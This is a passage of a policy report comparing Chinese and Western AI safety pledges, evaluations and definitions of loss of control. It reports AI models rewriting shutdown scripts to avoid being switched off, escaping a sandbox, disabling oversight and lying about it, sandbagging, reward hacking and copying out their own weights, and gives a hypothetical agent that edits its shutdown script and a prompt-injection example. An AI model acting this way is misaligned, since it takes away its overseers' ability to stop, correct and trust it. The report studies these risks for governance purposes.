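| Risk thresholds | Set levels at which severe risks would be intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Duty to stop | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the threshold | None |

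Some of the wording in the Chinese text is identical to that of the Seoul commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) takes this as good reason to believe that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text.

The Chinese promise is easier to check on safety teams, since a company either has a leader in charge of AI safety or it doesn't, but it is weaker on testing. The Chinese companies said they would focus their testing on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law. A model could do well on all of these without anyone checking whether it would help a terrorist grow a pathogen.

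The "baselines" are the nearest thing in the Chinese text to a threshold. A company that sets one must also describe how it will reduce risks, but it can still release a model without breaking its commitment if its safeguards prove inadequate. The Chinese companies also promised to manage risk throughout development, but tied their testing to release and updates. A model used only in a company's own laboratory could therefore go untested, even though some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

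The companies mention loss of control only in the commitment on research, where they promise to assess risks in new applications such as agents and robots, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". This is a promise to study the problem, and "uncontrollable elements" could mean anything from a robot that moves clumsily to a model that resists shutdown.

The Chinese text is stronger than the Seoul commitments on data and emergencies. Its signatories agreed to detect and deal with poisoned training data, run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure, and decide in advance who is accountable when something goes wrong. They also accepted a duty of care over open-source releases, which the companies at Seoul did not address separately.

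Singer suggests a political reason for the missing red lines. After its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, Beijing wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI, and a promise to stop might have looked too restrictive. Singer also argues that the pledge carries more weight than a private one would, because the industry ministry backs the AIIA. Singer says earlier AIIA work laid the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Two years after the pledge, no binding rule on frontier models has followed.

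### Who signed, and who signed again

Zhipu, now called Z.ai in English, was the only Chinese company to sign the frontier safety commitments at the Seoul summit, although the organisers had approached others. In mid-2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. At least one more company seems to have joined by then, since the report referred to signatories in the plural.

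The AIIA's first list is broader. It includes Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business. It also includes Huawei, the facial recognition company Megvii and two state telecoms groups, China Mobile and China Telecom. It does not include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

In July 2025 companies reaffirmed the pledge under CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek did not take part, and Singer and colleagues do not say why. Signing has poorly predicted companies' conduct, since DeepSeek and Moonshot later took some of the most concrete steps of any Chinese developer.

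### What the companies did in 2026

For a long time outsiders had little information about developers' safety work. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers published safety reports for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, sent nine developers a survey for its summer 2026 safety index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, and neither did America's xAI or France's Mistral.

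DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for frontier risks in this period but did not publish the results. This may have met the literal terms of its promise, because the AIIA signatories agreed to disclose their safety measures and tell the public about potential risks but did not promise to publish test results.

Z.ai was the first Chinese company to make a visible sacrifice for safety. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner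 of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

The concern about hacking was well founded. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 per cent. It was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench against 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. Z.ai was partly responsible for the concern, since Axios reports that it had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai also used its models to help defenders, and when it announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 flaws they had found in 269 open-source projects.

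A two-week delay gives the maintainers of those projects some time to fix the most serious flaws. But because Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start, the tests seem to have been meant more to improve the release than to decide whether to go ahead with it. Z.ai is also poorly placed to wait much longer. Its shares fell nearly 4 per cent on the day of the announcement, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst described its business as "on a completely unsustainable commercial footing".

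On 24 October, Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and still planned to publish the weights by 4 November (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent acted earlier in the process, limiting the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to make the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. For an open-weight model, limiting the training data has an advantage over a filter on the company's servers, because the model will lack that knowledge unless someone trains it further.

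When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights and system cards within days. A system card is a developer's account of what a model can do and how it was tested. Hy4's runs to 81 pages and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Keeping a model closed is weaker evidence of concern about safety, because a company may also do so to charge customers for it.

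ByteDance announced that it would put staff and computing power into safety work. In October 2026 its research unit, Seed, set up a department called Alignment & Preparedness, which the state-backed newspaper The Paper described as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites an internal email saying the department's work will include alignment training, risk monitoring and cooperation with outside evaluators. The department will also work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

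According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), Seed is recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and has promised them computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. If ByteDance keeps that promise, it will matter more than the number of hires, because safety researchers often compete with product teams for the same chips. But Volcano Engine had agreed 22 months earlier to set up specialised safety teams. ByteDance may well have had people doing this work elsewhere, but the fact that the department is new suggests that a signatory could interpret that commitment loosely.

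Much of this activity concerns people misusing models, especially for hacking. Following Chan's comparison with climate policy, one can look for sacrifices that censorship, commerce and diplomacy cannot explain. The best candidate is Moonshot's decision to give up abilities that some customers would have wanted. But a company that feared blame for a cyberattack would do the same even if it had no worries about AI escaping human control.

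### What outside tests found

Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks frontier risks each quarter in models from 15 developers. It covers four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, Concordia tests what a model can do and how safely it behaves, and combines the results in a risk index. A model that gains dangerous skills while its safeguards stay the same therefore gets a higher risk score.

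The first results, from 2025, give a baseline. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports how far the highest score on record had risen over the previous year:

- loss of control: 50 per cent
- biological risks: 38 per cent
- cyber offence: 31 per cent
- chemical risks: 17 per cent

OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low in all four areas. Scores for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models spiked early and then fell, at least in cyber offence.

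In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse begins with a request, so developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests by using thousands of examples. In a loss-of-control case, the user may have asked for something harmless, and the model misbehaves while carrying it out. A chatbot that explains how to make a bomb is also a greater commercial risk to its developer than one that does badly on a shutdown test.

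In August, Concordia announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The index measures performance on tests, so the rise does not mean that a catastrophe had become several times more likely. Concordia had launched a second version of its platform on 19 July, so changes in the tests could account for part of the rise.

On 26 November, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examined one model much more closely. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation for a fee agreed in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, and found its dangerous abilities below those of the best open and closed models in every area. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete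 attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biological tests.

The model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But when Concordia tested it without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With the provider's guardrails in place, it did so in 12 per cent. These rates may not reflect its normal behaviour, because it often recognised that it was taking this kind of test. It may have behaved better than usual as a result, or treated the shutdown as a puzzle with nothing at stake.

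The guardrails mattered as much against human attackers. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past the model's defences, its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Concordia worked only through DeepSeek's programming interface, so it could observe the model's behaviour but not its internal workings. The report also appeared more than three months after the August date in the model's name. The AIIA signatories had promised to test before release, but this evaluation cannot show whether DeepSeek did. Still, a company that wanted only good publicity would probably not have chosen to make the 40 per cent figure public.

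Researchers at a Shanghai laboratory linked to Fudan University ran safety tests on five of the leading open-weight models. According to Thorbecke, they could already detect and measure the basic ingredients of a loss of human control.

### What the people in charge say

Liang Wenfeng, who decides what DeepSeek builds as its founder and chief executive, co-wrote a company paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". The paper appeared shortly before DeepSeek had its model tested for loss of control. But "untrustworthy" can describe a confused agent as well as one that works against its users.

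Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that worried American developers, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted the need for balance. Xu was mainly warning about falling behind. Huawei sells AI chips and would benefit if other companies took his advice.

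The doubt was also out of date, because in August, as Reuters reported, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke cites a similar finding by the American company Frontier Security. Xu may still be right that the most serious risks arise at a level Chinese models have not reached, but that is a reason to prepare before they reach it.

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world". Z.ai has committed to more than most Chinese developers, because it signed both pledges and helped write the framework for open-weight models that Concordia published in November.

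### Why nobody can take over a released model

Human takeover depends on someone being able to control the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict what it does, replace it or switch it off for every customer at once. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run and stop their own copy, but nobody can stop every copy.

Suppose DeepSeek publishes a model in March and discovers in April that the model resists shutdown. DeepSeek can add a filter to its own service the same day, which might reduce the problem about as much as the guardrails did in Concordia's tests. For downloaded copies, it can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Careful users probably would, but a criminal who prefers the old version has no reason to. Z.ai acknowledged this lack of control with GLM-5.3, saying it would not be able to control how people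 modified or used the model after release.

Open weights also bring two older meanings of "controllable" into conflict. The 2018 standard on secure and controllable products protects customers from interference by their suppliers. An open-weight model meets that demand very well, because a customer such as a bank can run its own copy on a disconnected machine, and the developer cannot interfere or cut off supply. But this also makes an emergency recall impossible, because the developer and the Chinese state lose control over copies once they are downloaded.

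The size of the models still gives governments some leverage. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about three terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer, so the police could at least look for the data centres that host it. But smaller models run on personal devices, and they keep improving. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the British institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Chinese companies make most of the capable open models, so this issue largely concerns their releases.

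There are good arguments for releasing models openly anyway. DeepSeek says that openness speeds up research and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the guardrails on American frontier models prevented them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Beijing also has strategic reasons to allow open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights help offset China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to optimise for. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* adds that open weights have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. It concludes that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

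If no one can take back a released model, the decision to publish is the last chance for human control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a tiered approach, in which developers open a model only as far as its demonstrated safety allows. Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving the same way, towards releasing basic models freely, requiring security reviews for frontier ones and restricting the most sensitive to domestic use. The October export proposal has not changed the general policy. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

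On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek released a 12-page policy on systemic risk that requires one approval before a model goes online and another before anyone can download it. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each candidate model with the strongest open model available and with leading closed models offered through an API.

It is reasonable to ask what a release would add, because withholding a model protects few people if an equally capable one is already on the internet. But if every developer measures itself against the last release, the standard shifts each time, and open models could reach a very dangerous level through small steps, none of which looked reckless at the time. A fixed limit would prevent that. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which could provide such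 a limit if the company treats them as a reason to refuse publication regardless of what its rivals have done.

### How Western companies have kept their word

Western companies started with stronger promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, examined three early company policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

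Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But the Seoul signatories made no exception for competition, and a pledge that lapses when rivals continue gives little protection in a race.

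The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C-minus for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The previous edition of its index, *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave none more than a D. In that edition, the institute named Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose leaders were talking more openly about existential risk but had not produced credible plans to address it. The institute wants drastic action on AI, and its grades reflect that, but it held companies in both countries to the same demanding standard.

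Western companies still let outsiders see much more than Chinese companies do. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. Concordia, by comparison, tested a DeepSeek model from the outside, when it was already on the market.

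Anthropic has also published bad news about models it has not released. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes a 186-page report in which the company disclosed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5. The company also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Because Anthropic published this assessment, readers can object to it, just as critics could object when the American companies loosened their pledges.

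Most Chinese companies have never promised to stop, so they have had no commitment to loosen. DeepSeek's new policy is a step toward such a promise, since a model can now fail to qualify for open release. The company published the policy two days before the end of the period this report covers, and no model is publicly known to have been refused open release under it yet.

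## Where Chinese and Western ideas of loss of control match and differ

If a model refuses to stop during a test, a Chinese specialist may call that loss of control, while the International AI Safety Report would call it an early sign that loss of control might become possible. The two descriptions can rest on the same facts and differ only in their threshold for the term. Western writers also disagree with one another about that threshold.

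### No single Western definition

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed Western text addressed to developers. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" makes this a fairly low threshold. A model that ignores one stop order in fifty arguably meets it, even if its operator can always cut the power. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, sets a much higher threshold, under which regaining control has to be extremely costly or impossible.

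The Code is voluntary, but CSET explains that it is meant to help companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these obligations, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

AI companies work with their own versions of the idea of loss of control. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to future cases in which a misaligned model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct, modify or shut it down (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). This is close to the EU's wording, but it names misalignment as the cause. Anthropic recently estimated the narrower risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions.

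Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety group Apollo Research, looked for a common definition because lawmakers were already using the term, in California's Senate Bill 53 and in a bill before the US Senate. They didn't find one. Some writers included failures that already happen, and others meant only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. The team turned to scenarios instead, reviewing 130 works and extracting 12 of them. It compared these by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) summarises the three degrees that came out of this:

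- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little for the US government to treat it as a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The Chinese term *shikong* covers a range similar to that of the Western term "loss of control", from a misbehaving chatbot to the end of human control, so its breadth doesn't show that Chinese writers have misunderstood the idea.

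### Feature by feature

| | AIIA draft pledge (2019) | Framework 3.0 (2026) | EU Code (2025) | International AI Safety Report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What escapes | An AI system, probably a car, robot or app | Robots, agents and, in the extreme case, AI in general | A very advanced general-purpose model | One or more general-purpose systems |
| Cause | Not specified | Faults, attacks, or a model breaking rules to finish a task | Misalignment, deception, self-replication and similar traits | Mainly misalignment, sometimes a person's instructions |
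| Who loses control | "Humans", in practice the operator | Users and operators, ultimately humankind | "Humans", in practice mostly the developer | Everyone |
| Can people regain it? | Yes, by taking over | Not part of the concept | Irreversibility makes a risk more serious but is not required | No, or only at extreme cost |
| Remedy | Supervision and takeover | Law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Testing and safeguards, with no release until the risk is acceptable | Reviews research on alignment and oversight, recommends no policy |

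The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), still covers machines going out of control in the ordinary sense. In its section on robots and vehicles, TC260 warns that a single unit going out of control (单体失控) in an automated warehouse or a driverless fleet could set off a chain of accidents. It uses the same word for agents in its principle on preventing loss of control. English usage can be just as loose. The Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts wrote for a dialogue with Tsinghua University, has an entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". In one version of that crisis, governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate a conflict, though the AI may be working perfectly.

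Chinese and Western explanations of loss of control have come closest on its cause. TC260 writes that a model may break rules, take permissions and acquire outside resources to complete a task or goal. The model needs neither malice nor self-awareness, though self-awareness was part of the scenario in the first two editions. Bengio and colleagues describe similar behaviour in the laboratory, where models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

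The scholar Li Qiang's glossary entry for Tsinghua CISS quotes a 2025 white paper on agent safety that also gives a mismatched objective function as a cause of loss of control. An objective function states mathematically what a system is trying to achieve, so a mismatch is what Western researchers call goal misspecification. The white paper adds failures in managing resources, which are closer to ordinary faults. Western researchers consider ordinary faults too. Stix and colleagues allow that a "pure malfunction", with no misalignment behind it, could trigger a catastrophe once a highly capable system has enough access and permissions.

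Chinese and Western ideas are harder to reconcile on misuse. In a comment translated by the Carnegie Endowment, the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing gives two examples of existential risk from AI: people using it to develop weapons of mass destruction, and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour. Bengio and colleagues and the EU drafters put these under separate headings. Hong's grouping makes sense for a security official, who has to worry about both. But the two risks need different remedies, because a model that refuses to explain nerve agents may still resist being switched off.

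Chinese and Western writers also worry that people will slowly come to depend on AI, but both treat this as peripheral to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues discuss it partly in a separate chapter on human autonomy. TC260 lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the risks of companion and care robots. The fullest Chinese treatment is Wen Ping's essay in *Qiushi*.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that a system is outside *anyone's* control, so a stolen model that obeys the thief would not count. The EU drafters cover both theft and runaway models under security. They ask companies to guard against insider threats, including a model that copies out its own weights or sabotages its own training.

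The EU drafters also ask developers to consider risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power, and so whether too few people control AI. The principle that lists the interests TC260 protects doesn't mention concentration of power.

None of the Chinese definitions requires the loss of control to be permanent. This helps explain an apparent contradiction between two statements. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In September, a CAC official announced that an extreme loss-of-control risk had emerged. The summer's break-ins had changed the evidence, but under the stricter definition, which requires permanent loss, they were still only warnings.

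The most practical agreement between Chinese and Western sources is on limiting permissions. Apollo Research advises giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and TC260 lists excessive authorisation as a risk of agents. Limiting permissions works without knowing a model's goals, which nobody can yet measure well.

Western interest in emergency response is also greater than the contrast between Chinese monitoring and Western alignment suggests. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) call for comprehensive protocols for responding to loss of control, an approach that would be familiar to Chinese disaster officials.

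The clearest difference is that the EU Code bars signatories from developing, selling or using a model unless they judge its risks acceptable, while TC260 has no equivalent requirement. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, then add safeguards and assess it again. Each company judges the risks itself, which is a weakness, but it has to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification.

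### An agent that ignores an order to stop

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a two-hour software task in a sealed environment. After an hour, the developer orders it to stop. The agent edits the script that would have shut it down and keeps working until the developer cuts the power. Nobody outside the laboratory is affected.

| Text | How it would classify the incident | What it would require |
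|---|---|---|
| AIIA draft pledge | Loss of system control | Prompt human takeover and a more reliable system |
| Framework 3.0 | Inherent risk: behaviour deviates from expectations | Advice to treat the defect and monitor for it, with no binding duty to stop |
| International AI Safety Report | An early sign, not loss of control | Nothing, since it makes no policy recommendations |
| Seoul-style threshold | Depends on the threshold the company has set | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot bring the risk below it |
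| EU Code | Evidence of loss-of-control risk | Assessment, safeguards and retesting before release |

The AIIA's Article 5, in New America's translation, covers a system's whole lifecycle, including testing. Cutting the power arguably satisfies it, since a person did regain control in time. Article 6 would help here because it calls for developers to be able to monitor and reproduce a system's decisions, and an engineer who replayed the session would find the edited script. But the drafters didn't ask anyone to find out whether the agent would do the same outside the laboratory, where the tester might not be close enough to cut the power.

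TC260's box on unexpected autonomous behaviour in Framework 3.0 matches the incident almost word for word, since it covers models that tamper with their shutdown scripts. The developer would therefore know what had gone wrong and why it mattered, but the framework does not set a limit on how many such failures are acceptable.

Bengio and colleagues would say the agent has shown some ability and inclination to evade oversight, but had little opportunity to do harm in the sealed environment. They would also want to know its instructions, because evasion is less surprising from an agent told to finish its task no matter what than from one told to obey the tester above everything else.

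Under a Seoul-style policy, whether a company can deploy a model depends on the threshold the company chose. Even with guardrails, DeepSeek's V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 12 per cent of Concordia AI's relevant tests. A company that had set its limit at 5 per cent could not deploy the model until it found better safeguards. But the model would probably pass if the company had set its limit at the ability to copy itself to outside servers and survive there, because V4 Pro's ability to copy itself was limited. Both limits would satisfy the Seoul promise to set a threshold.

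Chinese regulators could add such thresholds without giving up their own approach. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares company safety policies with China's four-phase system for handling emergencies, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery. Chinese authorities had not yet worked out concrete mechanisms for the first two phases for AI. Testing models before deployment and planning safeguards for each level of danger would fill that gap. In this example, the failed shutdown would be the warning, and the developer would already know what it had to do next.

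Under the EU Code, the developer would have to reassess the agent's underlying model before release. If a similar model is already on the market, a near miss can also oblige the company to update its safety report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. TC260's emergency guide, by contrast, ranks such near misses low.

Changing the cause shows which texts can tell one failure from another:

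- *The stop order never arrives because of a network fault.* Bengio and colleagues would call this a reliability problem. TC260 would probably look for a defective component.
- *An attacker has hidden an instruction on a web page telling the agent to ignore its tester.* TC260 has entries for injected instructions and hijacked goals. By Bengio and colleagues' definition the agent is not beyond anyone's control if the attacker is directing it.
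- *The agent copies itself to other companies' servers and nobody can find all the copies.* Bengio and colleagues would now call it loss of control. TC260 would have reason to apply its derivative risk of AI escaping human control.

Under the 2019 draft, all of these count as loss of system control, and the response to each is takeover. Over seven years, Chinese drafters have come to make most of the distinctions that Western researchers make, but they still have no rule that attaches a consequence to them.

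### Close matches and false ones

TC260's box is the best Chinese equivalent of the Western concept, because each behaviour in it has a recognised English name:

- Altering a shutdown script is a form of what Bengio and colleagues call oversight evasion.
- Recognising a test requires situational awareness. Deliberately performing worse in it is "sandbagging", which the EU Code's signatories must try to minimise in their evaluations.
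- Exploiting flaws in a test to get a higher score is reward hacking.

TC260 places these behaviours, including refusal to shut down, near hallucination, and the EU drafters do much the same. Their list of model propensities includes hallucination, bias and poor reliability as well as power-seeking and resistance to goal changes. The difference in classification is that TC260 puts actual escape in a separate branch of its taxonomy, while the EU keeps causes and outcome in one entry. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading.

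"Safe and controllable" (安全可控) is a much poorer match for alignment. Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, while controllability concerns what people can do about it. A badly misaligned model is still controllable if it is isolated and people can switch it off. Without an off switch, even a perfectly aligned model is not controllable. Translating *kekong* ("controllable") as "aligned" would suggest that the 2019 drafters had recognized, or even solved, a problem they hardly mentioned.

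The Brookings glossary offers better equivalents. It defines "AI controllability" as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making and output. Its entry on "AI governability" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is very close to the AIIA's takeover clause.

Several other terms appear to match in Chinese and English but can still mislead readers. The Chinese term 价值对齐 is a literal translation of "value alignment", but the values differ. The EU drafters give disregard for fundamental rights as their example of misalignment with human values, whereas TC260 also uses the term when it raises concerns about unlawful output, including political content.

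The term "guardrails" raises a similar problem. Li's glossary entry lists them among the measures against loss of control, but the passage it quotes from Framework 2.0 describes filters on a model's inputs and outputs, meant to keep generated content controllable, compliant and safe. Such a filter might catch a request for a bomb recipe or a remark about Taiwan, but it might not detect an agent editing a script unless it were designed to monitor the agent's actions as well as its text.

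The Chinese pledge and the Seoul commitments both include "red-teaming". China Media Project points out that in China's content standards, the term covers the bank of politically sensitive test questions. A company could therefore report thorough red-teaming without having tested for deception.

### Does translation manufacture agreement?

Alex Colville objects that Western readers, misled by shared vocabulary, see a consensus that doesn't exist. As an example, Colville cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

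Li's bilingual glossary entry shows how this can happen without any intention to deceive. One of the consensus-building measures in the Chinese text is that developers regularly test whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. The English version says they "will be required" to do so. An American official who read only the English could reasonably conclude that China had a testing rule for loss of control. Nothing about this mistranslation looks wrong, which makes it more dangerous than another in the same entry. There, the English warns that extremists may obtain weapons knowledge "without insufficient management", which reverses the Chinese meaning, but most readers will guess what Li meant.

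The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua tried to prevent such misunderstandings by defining terms, but this work was itself misunderstood. China Daily reported that the dialogue had produced a "shared glossary", while Brookings describes parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts, written separately so that each side could see what the other meant. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told the newspaper that the exercise was about understanding why the two sides define things differently, as well as agreeing on definitions.

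The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The second half of Li's definition, on failed oversight, is very similar. The first half covers any system that doesn't run as people intended, which the American definition does not include. Negotiators would miss this difference if they translated only the term, but if they compared the definitions, they could agree on the second half and debate the first.

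The best reply to Colville is that precise descriptions of behaviour keep their meaning in translation much better than labels do. If an engineer in Hangzhou and another in London each built a test from TC260's sentence on shutdown scripts, they would build much the same test. Both would give a model a task, order it to stop and check whether it had changed the script. If they worked from "ensure value alignment" instead, one might write questions about national unity and the other might look for hidden goals. Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, already tests Chinese and American models for loss-of-control risks on a single platform.

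This reply counters the claim that *all* apparent agreement comes from translation. It doesn't show that Chinese officials care as much about a failed shutdown as about a forbidden answer. Colville could accept everything in TC260's box and still maintain that censorship comes first. Even precise descriptions leave room for dispute. TC260 calls the behaviour "unexpected" (非预期) and refers to permissions taken "without authorisation", and both phrases depend on whose expectations and whose authority count. In a test, the tester's plainly do, but once a system is deployed, the user, the company and the state might all claim that theirs do.

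Europe has a smaller version of the same problem. The Code's official text exists only in English, and the Future of Life Institute offers machine translations and asks readers to report mistakes. A Spanish engineer who reads *seguridad* must tell from context whether it means safety or security, much as a Chinese reader does with *anquan*. The instruction to check whether people can shut a model down is easier to translate.

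Gradual dependence on AI can't be tested this way. A log file won't show when a hospital's doctors stopped questioning the machine, and terms such as "human autonomy" and Wen's "subjectivity" (主体性) come from different philosophical traditions. Chinese and Western writers may well fear the same thing, but their wording is much weaker evidence of this than a sentence about a shutdown script would be.

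## What the overlap allows governments to agree on

Governments could agree to check whether a model tampers with its shutdown script, because Chinese and American engineers would build much the same test. So far, the two governments have agreed mainly on broader language. Since 2023 they have joined a declaration on frontier AI, promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Xi and Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, but it is unclear whether officials held the separate AI session planned for that month.

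### From Bletchley to Washington

| Date | Occasion | What the two governments agreed | What it requires of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Frontier AI could do catastrophic harm | Nothing specific |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | No joint statement | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Restraint in one decision, with no checks |
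| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Nothing signed on AI | Nothing |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Meet in November and set up the channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military actions, by the American account | Unclear |

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union named deliberate misuse and unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as two sources of danger from frontier AI. Ten months later, TC260 published its first account of AI escaping human control. Joining the declaration required little of China because it set no rules for developers. China also attended the Seoul summit but did not join the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed a declaration that the United States refused to sign.

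American and Chinese diplomats and security officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. They held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

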